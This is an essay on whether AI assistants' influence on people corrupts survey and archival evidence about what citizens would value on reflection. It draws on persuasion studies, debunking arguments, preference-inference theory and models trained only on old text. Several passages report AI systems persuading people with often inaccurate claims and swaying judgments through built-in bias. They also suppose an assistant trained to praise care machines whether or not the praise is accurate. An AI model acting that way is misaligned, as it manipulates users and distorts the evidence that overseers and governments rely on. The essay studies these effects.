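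Some researchers are less worried. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study led by Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific. Gordon and colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Gordon thinks the flagged responses mostly came from older scripted bots, because they were much worse than a modern chatbot's. But Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who include Gordon, argue in a manuscript that Westwood and others overstate the danger and mix up different risks. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the manuscript.

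Results from Zhang and colleagues, who do not work for a platform, support Gordon's claim that few respondents on the better platforms seem to be machines. The two groups disagree more about Mechanical Turk, although both rank it last by a wide margin.

Real people who use AI to help with their answers are harder to detect. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, close to a third of crowd workers report using language models on text-heavy tasks. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove they used a chatbot, but it is hard to see why so many people would need to copy or paste to give their own opinion. Zhang and colleagues admit that their tests may not catch this kind of help.

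Interviewing people in person would keep AI systems from answering in their place and prevent most AI help with answers, but it would not undo any effect that years of talking to AI assistants have already had on them.

### Asking a model instead of the public

Some researchers ask a language model, instead of human respondents, to answer as if it were a person of a certain age, sex and political outlook. This is inexpensive, and it lets the government ask questions that nobody asked citizens in the past. It could tell a model to answer as a 58-year-old bus driver who lived before the assistants and whose father can no longer dress himself, and ask what the driver would want after a year of reading about care.

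A model's answer about what bus drivers think may already reflect the influence of AI. The model learned their views mainly from text that people wrote, which may include several years of articles and forum posts by people who had been talking to assistants. Its developers then trained it further to be helpful and agreeable, which may have given it views on machine care that no bus driver ever expressed. If its answers later appear in reports that other models learn from, the same influence can be counted twice.

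Simulating more people doesn't correct the model's errors. Individual oddities would average out over ten thousand interviews with real citizens, but simulated answers from one model all share its errors, however many there are. The government would therefore get a very precise estimate of what the model predicts citizens think.

Such answers can still have some value. A model might predict well how present-day citizens would respond to a new survey, and researchers can check this by running the survey. They can't survey citizens from the time before the assistants, so the government would rely on the model most where nobody can test its predictions.

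### Whether any evidence escapes

Not all evidence about idealized values is shaped by AI. For example, AI had no effect on the wording of a diary that somebody wrote in 1985 and left in a drawer, although AI may influence the person who interprets the diary.

The claim is more plausible for evidence that people produce today, but the studies don't establish it. Even the highest estimate leaves 11% of biomedical papers without a detectable excess of AI vocabulary, and in late 2024 most of the text in consumer complaints showed no sign of AI. Some AI-assisted text surely goes undetected, and writers who don't use chatbots read people who do. These are reasons to think the true figure is higher than the measured one, but they don't show that it is 100%.

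The persuasion trials report averages, which don't show how much any particular person moved. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that a quarter of the people moved by 52 and the rest did not move. In the experiment on social media, praise from the assistant led about ten more people in every hundred to think social media was good for society. Most of the others may well have given the same answer with or without the praise.

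Evidence can also be free of AI's influence when its source is not, because evidence is AI-shaped only if the evidence itself would have been different in the silent history. A citizen who has talked to an assistant every day for five years, and has changed her mind about a dozen things as a result, will still say that it is wrong to leave an old man lying in a dirty bed. She would have said so in the silent history too, so that answer is not AI-shaped, though her answer of 40 on the care scale might be.

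Which of her answers are safe depends on how deep the influence goes, and researchers have mostly measured shallow effects. Changes in wording are well documented across whole populations for roughly the three years after ChatGPT's release. Changes of opinion on a single issue are well documented in experiments, but the longest follow-up among these studies was ten months, and by then little of the change was left. Some experiments test judgments that aren't about values. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, for example, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI system that the researchers had made slightly biased. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about a third of the time. It is only a guess that someone who defers to an AI about faces would also defer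 to one about her father's care.

Lasting changes in values matter most here, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses them most directly. The claim in its title is much stronger than the persuasion trials support, since even a maximally persuasive AI had a lasting effect of only a couple of points in those trials. Both could be right if moral values are easier to change than views on policy, perhaps because people have heard fewer arguments about them, or if changes in values last longer. Confidence in either explanation would require several independent replications with follow-ups much longer than ten months.

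No study can yet show what a lifetime of exposure does. ChatGPT has existed for less than four years, and it will be decades before the children growing up with such systems choose their parents' care. The government in the care example can't infer from the fading effects in these trials that its citizens' values are intact, or from the size of the immediate effects that the assistants caused the fall from 70 to 40.

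## When evidence shaped by AI still carries information

Maria and Joan, two citizens of the talking history, both answered 70 on the care scale before the assistants came into wide use, and both answer 55 today. Maria worried that a machine would bruise her father when it lifted him, until her assistant told her, correctly, that current machines bruise people less often than nurses do. Joan learned no such fact, but her assistant has mentioned care machines in a friendly tone several hundred times, and she has picked up some of that friendliness.

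Both answers are AI-shaped, because neither woman would say 55 in the silent history. But Maria would have learned about the bruises under the idealization procedure anyway, since it includes full information. Her answer is probably now closer to what she would want on reflection. Joan's answer is *contaminated*, meaning the influence changed it without tracking V.

An influence tracks V if it would have affected people differently had they been people who would want something different on reflection. If Maria had never worried about bruises and had wanted a nurse so that her father had somebody to talk to, the news about bruises would have left her at 70. Had Joan wanted a nurse for the conversation, she would have heard the same friendly remarks and probably still drifted to 55.

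Many influences depend partly on what people value and partly push in one direction regardless. An assistant might tell people only true things about care machines but leave out everything that counts against the machines. Each fact moves only the people who care about it. But the people whom the missing facts would have moved the other way stay where they are, so the average drifts toward machines whatever V is.

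Joan's new answer could still be right. If 55 happens to be what she would want on reflection, the friendly remarks led her to the correct number by luck. So even if the government knew V, it couldn't test for contamination by checking whether an answer is close to V.

Contamination also requires that the assistants' influence can fail to track V. The dated definition ensures this, because Joan's drift does not help determine V. This metaphysical independence prevents the assistants from changing V, but it also makes it possible for them to mislead people about it.

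### Evolution as an earlier suspect

Philosophers have long argued about whether learning what caused a value should make people doubt it. Street (2006) makes the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, where the cause is natural selection. She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are valuable whatever anybody thinks of them or would think on reflection. Creatures that valued their own survival and looked after their young left more descendants than creatures that didn't, and Street asks how this selection pressure is related to the truth about value.

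A realist could answer that evolution's influence on our value judgments has nothing to do with whether they are true. Street says that would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, so if the realist's answer is right, most of our judgments about value are probably wrong.

A realist could also answer that evolution favoured ancestors who could see the truth about value, because seeing it helped them survive. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival explains the same facts with fewer assumptions. On the rival account, judging that we should return favours helped our ancestors because it got them to return favours, much as a reflex gets a hand off a hot surface. The judgment doesn't need to be true to have this effect. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends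 the realist on this point and argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed.

Street also considers whether people could correct for evolution's influence on their values by reflecting. She replies that reflection always tests some value judgments against others, so if evolution has distorted all of them, the judgments people use as tests are distorted too.

The same worry applies to a citizen who tries to correct her own answer for AI influence. When Joan asks herself whether she minds a machine washing her father, she consults her views on dignity and patience, and her assistant may have talked about those too. But Street's reply depends on the influence having reached all of her views. Evolution had all of human history to do that, whereas AI assistants arrived when Joan was an adult with settled opinions. If her assistant hasn't altered her conviction that nobody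 should humiliate an old man, she has at least one independent view she can use to examine the others. A child who grows up with an assistant may have fewer views that it hasn't influenced.

Street rejects realism in favor of views on which truths about value depend on people's own attitudes. These include the view that a person's reasons are whatever she would judge them to be after bringing her judgments into balance. Idealized values fit this kind of view. Evolution helps determine V because it produced the people from whom the procedure starts, but the assistants don't, because they came after the chosen date. Someone can therefore accept Street's response to the problem evolution raises and still worry about the assistants.

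Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, doubt that this way out is complete. They ask what such arguments mean for people who must choose values for an AI system to act on. Their first example is adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery takes away your grounds for the belief, which philosophers call *undercutting* it, but gives you no evidence about where baobabs grow.

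They then imagine somebody who thinks wasting food is always wrong. If moral facts depend on what people would conclude with full information, and fully informed people would drop this belief because of certain facts about evolution, then evidence for those facts is evidence against the belief. In the care example, the citizens of the chosen date might learn, as part of P, that they dislike having machines in the house mainly because of a frightening film everyone saw at school. Some would keep the dislike and others would drop it. The origin of a preference can therefore affect V, because people may respond to learning it.

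### What learning the cause should change

Dale and Saad distinguish global debunking arguments, which cast doubt on every value in some domain, from local ones, which cast doubt on only a few. Global arguments would undermine more values but are arguably less plausible, because people may reasonably reject an argument rather than overhaul most of what they believe. The complaint about care machines is local, so the citizens can still use plenty of other values to assess it.

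Even a local argument can prove too much. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, begins with the taunt that you only believe something because you are a liberal, a Christian or an American. Nearly every belief about politics or religion has some cause like that. Roger White argued in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that learning such a cause seldom gives us a reason for doubt beyond familiar ones such as disagreement. Vavova holds, roughly, that an influence should lower our confidence to the extent that it gives us good independent reason to think we are mistaken. According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which defends Street, Vavova has also objected that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything.

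On Vavova's view, the government can't dismiss the survey merely because the citizens have been talking to assistants. It needs a reason to think that the assistants mislead people, such as a record showing that training rewarded them for praising machines whether or not the praise was accurate. Without that record, the government may be in what Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls a "gray case", where learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi thinks that people in this position have a reason to investigate, which seems right for the government too, since inspecting training records costs less than hiring carers.

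### Wanting what is available

The assistants are one possible cause of the change in preferences, but the citizens may also have stopped wanting what they couldn't get. The country's mix of care stayed at 40 throughout, and the average preference fell from 70 to exactly 40.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this kind of change a standard topic in philosophy and economics, under the name *adaptive preferences*. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster contrasts this with learning. A fox who has tasted the grapes and found them sour will still leave them alone if somebody lowers the branch, but a fox who was only consoling himself will probably want them again.

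The government could test for resignation by convincing a random sample of citizens that a human carer is now available for their parents, then asking them the survey question again. If their average jumped to 65, resignation would explain much of the fall. If it stayed at 40, resignation would be a poor explanation, but the experiment couldn't tell Maria's case from Joan's, because fondness for machines that came from years of friendly remarks would persist after the offer of a human carer just as knowledge would.

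Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warns against treating people who have adapted to hardship as if they had no judgment. A woman who gives her husband most of the food may be making the best bargain open to her. For Khader, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense only if it conflicts with a basically flourishing life, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. Such a preference is a reason to talk with the person, but it doesn't by itself entitle anyone to overrule them.

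A preference for machine care may well pass Khader's test, because many people could live decently with it, but it could still be contaminated. Khader asks when outsiders may doubt what somebody wants, whereas contamination depends only on how the assistants' influence relates to V.

### What a contaminated survey is worth

Arguments about where a belief came from can make evidence look either sound or worthless. Dale and Saad avoid this binary by asking how large an error an argument suggests, since slightly wrong values may still lead to tolerable results. The government can ask the same about its survey, and an invented model illustrates the answer with numbers.

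Before any survey, suppose the government's best guess is that V is 55, with a *standard deviation* of 15. This means that it gives V about a two-in-three chance of lying within 15 points of 55. It then surveys the citizens, and

average report = V + A + noise.

A is the shift that the assistants have produced in the average answer. It is independent of V, so it carries no information about V. The noise is the uninformative variation between citizens' answers. Its standard deviation is 20 for one person and 20/√n when the government averages n people's answers.

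A large shift need not do any harm. If a bathroom scale always reads three kilos too heavy, its owner subtracts three kilos. If the government knew that the assistants had lowered the average by exactly 20, it would add 20 to the reading of 40 and proceed as if the assistants had kept quiet. Trouble comes only from not knowing how large the shift is. Suppose the government's best guess for A is −20, and write s for its uncertainty about A, again as a standard deviation. After the survey, its remaining uncertainty about V is

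1 / √(1/15² + 1/(s² + 20²/n)).

| What the government has | Uncertainty about V |
| --- | --- |
| No survey | 15.0 |
| 400 respondents, and it knows the shift exactly | 1.0 |
| 400 respondents, s = 5 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited respondents, s = 5 | 4.7 |
| 400 respondents, s = 60 | 14.6 |
| Two very large sources with independent shifts, s = 5 for each | 3.4 |
| The same two sources, with shifts correlated at 0.8 | 4.5 |

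When s is 5, the survey is contaminated but very useful. It moves the government's best guess to about 59.5 and raises the probability that V is above the threshold of 50 from 63% to about 98%. Surveying the entire country instead of 400 people would barely improve the estimate, because more respondents reduce only the noise.

When s is 60, which on a scale of 0 to 100 amounts to having no idea, the survey provides almost no information, raising the probability that V is above 50 from 63% to 64%. The citizens could have given the same answers in both cases. The survey is more informative in one of them only because the government knows more about the assistants.

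The government can't get that knowledge from the survey. A reading of 40 fits a V of 60 with a shift of −20 just as well as it fits a V of 40 with no shift. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model *identifiable* if unlimited data from it would recover its hidden quantities. The survey identifies only the sum V + A. Any limit on the shift has to come from another source, such as comparisons between people whom the assistants have influenced to different degrees.

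Adding a second source, such as the letters people write about care homes, helps if its shift is independent of the survey's. The letters may then be too favourable to machines where the survey is too hostile, and averaging the two cancels part of the error. But the letter writers use the same assistants as the survey respondents. With a correlation of 0.8 between the shifts, the second source reduces the uncertainty by only about 0.2 points, and adding more sources like it would never bring the uncertainty below 4.3. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, make a similar point about personal archives. Copying a claim through five summaries doesn't produce five original sources, and even sources with separate origins can be correlated.

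### The gap that AI did not cause

In the model so far, people whom no assistant had influenced would report V plus noise. In reality, their opinions would also differ from V because they haven't had full information or years to reflect. Suppose the gap between the average present opinion and V has a standard deviation of 8 and is independent of V and of the shift.

With unlimited respondents, the government would now be left with an uncertainty of 7.1 if there were no assistants, and 8.0 with the assistants and an s of 5. Contamination therefore adds 0.9, and most of the uncertainty would remain without it.

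That result depends on the invented numbers. On a question that people have thought through carefully, the gap might be only 2. The uncertainty would then be 2.0 without the assistants and 5.1 with them, so contamination would be the main problem. AI influence may therefore do the most relative damage to evidence about people's most considered opinions, if it affects those opinions.

The model also includes the assistants only as a source of error, although Maria's assistant taught her something. If the assistants teach people enough to halve the gap, from 8 to 4, but still produce the same contaminating shift, the uncertainty falls to 5.9. That is lower than the 7.1 the government would have faced if nobody had used an assistant. In this model, the assistants improve the evidence overall once they reduce the gap to below about 6.2.

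A government that threw out every AI-shaped answer would lose this benefit. It is less clear whether real assistants provide it, because the AI systems in the persuasion trials changed people's minds with claims that were often inaccurate.

### Values that fit any behaviour

The model assumes that what people say reflects what they want, once the government has allowed for known kinds of error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much this assumption matters. The paper is about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers what a person wants from what they do. Most methods assume that people pursue their aims more or less rationally, with some random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer their aims and mistakes together.

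Armstrong and Mindermann write R for a person's reward function and π for her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. A *planner*, p, turns wants into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, laziness and confusion:

p(R) = π

They assume, in the machine's favor, that it already knows π completely. It can then predict everything she will ever do, so more observations would add nothing.

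Suppose Joan visits her father every Sunday. She may love him and know how to show it. She may want him to be miserable, but be so bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite. Or she may want nothing and visit by reflex. All three accounts predict the same visits. More generally, every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, because some planner maps R to π.

This leaves the machine unable to rule out very bad outcomes. *Regret* is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the machine does for Joan, there is some possible R for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

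### Why simplicity doesn't help

The account in which Joan hates her father sounds absurd, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest account that fits. Scientists reject strange theories on these grounds all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, and they find three absurd accounts that do very well:

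- Joan wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever she wants.
- Joan wants only to do, at each moment, whatever π prescribes, and she does it.
- Joan wants to avoid doing what π prescribes, and she always chooses the action she wants least.

A program for any account that fits Joan's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate that behaviour. Each of the three accounts adds only a line or two to a program that generates it, so no account that fits can be much simpler than these.

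Simplicity is an especially poor test of whether Joan wants something or its opposite. Any sensible account (p, R) of her combines a planner p with wants R. Suppose we reverse both, so that she hates what she loved and pursues the opposite of whatever she wants. The two reversals cancel, and (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the account in which she hates her father is about as simple as the one in which she loves him.

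The paper also conjectures that a sensible account is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account has to specify which of Joan's choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, people changed what they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change her mind when somebody argues with her.

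Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation can't supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

One source of such assumptions might be the way a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better than hers. In this hand, the two aims are opposites. Knowing whether Alice estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner would help us determine her aim, provided we could tell which part of her thinking was which.

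They also apply the framework to manipulation. If an advertisement gets people to buy something, a naive system may conclude that they really like it. It could equally conclude that their wants haven't changed and that the advertisement has made them worse at choosing what they want. Both conclusions fit all their behaviour. So even a complete record of Joan's behaviour, with and without her assistant, wouldn't show whether the assistant changed what she wants or led her to choose badly. The government would need a normative assumption to say that her answer is contaminated at all.

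### Objections and ways around the result

One objection is that the argument would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and they too could construct an absurd account, such as a law that lists everything that happens, but nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics. A second part of the objection is that a sensible account of Joan may be complex and still be the simplest available. Her behaviour comes from a brain full of wants and habits, and the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might have to represent them.

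This is a good reply to the conjecture that sensible accounts are much more complex, but a weaker one to the reversed account. If two theories in physics make all the same predictions, an engineer can use either one to build a bridge. But two accounts of Joan that make all the same predictions can lead a machine to do opposite things, either helping her visit her father or keeping her away. The reversed account may be slightly longer, but a difference of a few characters in a program seems a poor reason to believe that she loves her father.

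*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related distinction between predicting people and working out their preferences in order to satisfy them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we predict people by treating them as having beliefs and desires. We can check that practice by seeing whether the predictions come true, but good predictions don't show that we have done well at working out someone's preferences in order to satisfy them.

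More modest assumptions can reveal a lot when the question is narrow. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts and must trade one kind of mistake against another. A night nurse, for example, has to decide whether to wake the doctor. An observer can learn how she weighs a false alarm against a missed emergency from her decisions in doubtful cases, but learns little from the obvious ones. Laidlaw and Russell show that observers can sometimes recover the exact trade-off even from somebody who doesn't decide optimally, and that more uncertainty makes this easier. The observers can do this because they assume in advance what kind of decision the person is making.

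de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, relies on the connections between one value and another. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten other things that people value, such as their health. In another of his examples, Miriam gets vaccinated. She values the vaccine only because she wants to avoid the flu, so if she learned that it didn't work, she would presumably stop wanting it.

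The government could use this method to look for one kind of contamination by asking citizens why they answered as they did. If a man prefers machines because his assistant told him, falsely, that they never drop anyone, the government can estimate what he would say without that belief. The method helps much less with Joan, who has no particular reason for her answer. It also assumes that people want the means to their ends, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation alone cannot supply.

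A survey from the silent history would also need assumptions like these, but its citizens would judge one another's mistakes without having heard the assistants praise machine care. In the talking history, people may have come to believe that anyone who turns down a care machine does so out of irrational fear. An estimate of V that relied on their judgment would count every refusal as an error.

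## Evidence from before widespread AI use

The government can't survey the silent history, but the two histories are identical until the assistants arrive. A letter written before then contains the same words in both, so the assistants cannot have shaped it. Old records are therefore the obvious place to look for evidence that the assistants haven't influenced.

People who build instruments for detecting extremely faint radiation, such as the counters that measure radioactivity in a human body, similarly used *low-background steel*, which was made before the first nuclear tests in 1945. Some of it was salvaged from sunken warships. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and since those tests the atmosphere has carried traces of radioactive material, some of which ends up in the steel. Everything Everywhere's *Low Background Steel* explains that hardly anyone else needs to care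 about this contamination.

*The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) credits John Graham-Cumming, then the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, with comparing text from before ChatGPT to pre-nuclear steel. His post *Low-background Steel* (June 2025) describes his online catalogue of such material, which includes a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. Lab News' *Lab Babble* compares the Internet Archive, which has indexed over a trillion web pages, to the same steel.

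The comparison only goes so far. Steel from a 1910 warship works as well in a detector as steel from 1940, but a 1910 diary and a 1940 diary come from different people with different worries. The government has to ask four things about any old record:

- Was it free of AI influence of every kind?
- Whose values does it record?
- Does it bear on machine care, which hardly anyone used to think about?
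- Does it show what people concluded after reflection, or only their opinions of the day?

AI influence began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although that date is a convenient dividing line. Search engines were ranking pages in the 1990s, social networks were ranking posts by about 2010, and some people were generating text with GPT-3 in 2020. Wikipedia's volunteers may have written every word of their articles themselves but found most of their sources through a ranking algorithm.

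The starting state, S, includes any effects that ranking systems had already had on people by its date, just as it includes the effects of their schooling. A government that also wants to judge those systems needs an earlier date for S and older records.

### Proving that a record is old

Anyone can put a false date on a document, so a letter dated 1985 may be recent. A campaign willing to pay for false survey responses might also pay for a few hundred touching letters with false dates.

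A paper letter held in a library since 1986, with a matching catalogue entry, is hard to fake in bulk. For a digital file, an archive can compute a hash, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file, and print it in a newspaper. If the file still gives the same code thirty years later, it existed by the day the newspaper came out. The match doesn't show who wrote the file or whether they meant what they wrote. A capture date from the Internet Archive similarly shows that a page existed by that date, provided the archive's records are secure. Lab News mentions that the Internet Archive suffered a major cyberattack in 2024.

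Most wrong dates have more ordinary causes. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913 and tried to keep out anything later. They had to remove library stamps that modern librarians had added. They also relied on catalogue dates, which for a journal may give the year the series began, so later volumes of long-running journals got in, including one that dealt with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) warn about old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

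AI transcription can also contaminate a correctly dated record. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems read scanned pages more accurately than older software but tend to insert modern facts. In a Hacker News thread titled *History LLMs* (iamwil, 2025), a commenter married to a historian described a milder version, in which the best models smooth over 18th-century documents and leave modern words in them. So a transcript of the diary that has been in a drawer since 1985 can be AI-shaped, though it can still be checked against the paper copy.

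### What people told pollsters

Researchers for the World Values Survey have interviewed people in dozens of countries about family, work, religion and politics since 1981. The earliest interviews predate recommendation systems, but the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, came after their introduction. Pollsters try to reach a cross-section of the population, including people who leave no letters in library archives.

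A survey from the time is also safer than asking people now what their society used to value. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes research on the "illusion of moral decline". People consistently believe that others used to be kinder and more honest, but in surveys repeated over decades, people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed fairly stable. Older citizens asked today might likewise recall that everyone once wanted to nurse their own parents, even if that was never true.

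Some older surveys included questions close to the government's. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, interviewers asked whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey for the European Union, 60% of respondents wanted to ban robots from the care of children, the elderly and disabled people.

That second result predates ChatGPT by a decade and is about exactly the right subject, but few of the respondents had ever used a robot. If a woman pictured a factory arm lifting her mother out of bed, she was rejecting a machine nobody now proposes to buy. In Sobel's terms, her preference was only about the machine she imagined, so she had none about today's care machines.

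### Earlier deliberations and widely shared values

Surveys also tend to record what people say after a few seconds' thought, whereas records of past deliberations come closer to reflective judgement. In 2017 the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, who came from the general public, spent two weekends considering how the country should respond to its ageing population. After expert presentations and discussion, they voted by large majorities for more public spending on care for older people and for putting home care on a legal footing. No chatbot drafted their statements, and they weren't choosing between nurses and machines.

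Past deliberations on other subjects can still help with the government's problem. The political scientist James Fishkin devised *deliberative polls*, in which organizers question a sample of people before and after a weekend of briefings and discussion. If the average answer on comparable subjects typically moves by about 8 points, the government has a rough idea of how much more information would change the citizens' opinions. The earlier model of the care survey used an invented number for this change. However, a weekend is much shorter than a year, and the organizers chose the experts.

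Values that very different societies already share may be the most likely to survive any reasonable procedure for idealizing them. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives and returning favours. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for openly taking what belonged to others.

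Such wide agreement is good evidence that approval of helping one's family doesn't depend on anything an assistant said. The judgments may agree because all humans share an evolutionary history, which doesn't count as contamination for this baseline. However, an ethnographer may have heard mostly from a society's elders, and none of this evidence concerns advice on procurement. A son can help his father by sitting with him, hiring a nurse or buying a machine. The findings support the verdict against neglect, which nobody disputed, but they don't help in choosing between 45 and 60.

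### Models that stop at a date

Researchers can't put new questions to an archive. Some hope to get around this by training language models only on old text and questioning the models instead.

Telling an ordinary model to pretend it is 1913 doesn't work well. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding that models told to ignore what they know still show a 52% gap from true ignorance. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say no prompt can fully remove a model's hindsight. They and their colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models each trained only on text from before a cut-off date between 1913 and 1946.

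Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a larger model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases. A model trained only on such text will continue a passage but won't hold a conversation, so they then trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old books with a regular structure. Next they had a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score how well talkie followed instructions, and trained talkie to score higher. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations with another Claude model. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and report that one earlier version spoke in listicles after this process.

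Luo and colleagues were stricter with their own model, TypewriterLM. Each answer in its training examples could use only words from a passage in a pre-1913 document, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A Claude model still wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and people then checked the questions for knowledge from after that period.

Some facts from after a model's cut-off date still leak into its training data. Talkie can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and can give some details of the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues asked several such models about events from after their cut-off dates, and none recalled more than 0.9% of them, even by a lenient standard. However, by a stricter standard, TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of events from before its cut-off, and talkie 34.5%. When a model also does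 badly on events it should have learned about, a low score on later events is weaker evidence that later facts were kept out.

Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) formalizes the requirement that the text used to test a model be statistically independent of the text used to train it. Researchers can rely on the date for a news event, since nobody wrote about the event before it happened, but an attitude to nursing homes has no such date. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model could contain later social values that their tests don't detect.

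Filters can miss values for the same reason. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using gpt-5-nano, a present-day model, to keep only "timeless" examples for later training. The model is instructed to flag factual claims that could become outdated. "A daughter should look after her father herself" contains no such claim, and neither does the opposite opinion, so either could pass the filter whatever year it came from.

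### What a dated model's answer is evidence of

If the government asked talkie whether a machine should wash an old man, the answer would not be a poll of people in 1930, even if talkie contained no leaks.

In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking 100 copies of talkie what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. When he asked about age, profession and home, the replies described mostly men, surprisingly often Londoners, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. These are the people whose writing reached print. In Luo and colleagues' collection, nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library, while 0.07% comes from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London court where servants and labourers also gave evidence. A laundress who nursed her father in 1890 probably had firm views about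 caring for a parent, but she is unlikely to have published them.

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* separates claims about texts, about what it calls discourse, and about populations. A historical model may show which arguments about ageing parents were common in print, but showing what most people believed also requires evidence about the people who weren't in print. Historical models also cover a limited range of languages, though *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds models of Polish from before 1918 and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) adds one of Classical Chinese.

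Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well models represent the past, using 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. In the hardest tasks, a model had to write something that a particular kind of person could have written, such as a contributor to *The Theosophical Forum* in 1903. Genuine passages average 90 on the benchmark's scale. GPT-5.6 did best of the models with 71.7, and the better version of talkie scored 32.9. Present-day models are therefore much better at this imitation than talkie, which wasn't trained on later texts. However, Underwood and colleagues noticed that present-day models wrote exaggeratedly pious female characters, and a government asking about filial duty could easily get a similar caricature.

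Talkie did better on another test, which compared the probabilities each model assigned to the authentic answers and to false ones. Even on that test, no model scored well enough to be a firm basis for research.

Models with more recent cut-offs would suit the care example better. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, a family of models called ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Its developers built it so that financial forecasts couldn't draw on knowledge of the future. The government could try to run P on a stand-in for S by taking the version for its chosen date, training it further on the facts about care machines, and asking it again.

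Yakura and colleagues propose an experiment with a model whose training data stops in 1930. Researchers would continue training one copy on material from the next twenty years and another on the same material with the Second World War removed, much like the talking and silent histories. Someone would have to write most of the second collection, because nearly all text from those years mentions the war. Yakura and colleagues don't claim that either copy would represent a possible history, and they point out that there is no record to check the altered one against. Even the ordinary 1930 model can be checked only on questions that pollsters asked at the time. The government would have the same difficulty with its retrained model, because the citizens of the chosen date never learned those facts.

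### Present-day readers of old records

People today also have to decide which records to consult and what they mean. Göttlich and colleagues describe researchers who use current language models to classify more text than a person could read. Some sort British wills from 1300 to 1850 by whether their religious language was sincere or conventional, and others classify proverbs by the values they express.

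In an invented letter from 1978, a widow writes, "Mrs Bell comes in on Tuesdays and I can't complain." She may be content, or she may have stopped expecting her daughter to visit. If a model has learned to treat outside help as good, it could classify thousands of such letters as expressing contentment. Historians could classify a random sample of the original letters by hand and check where their classifications differ from the model's.

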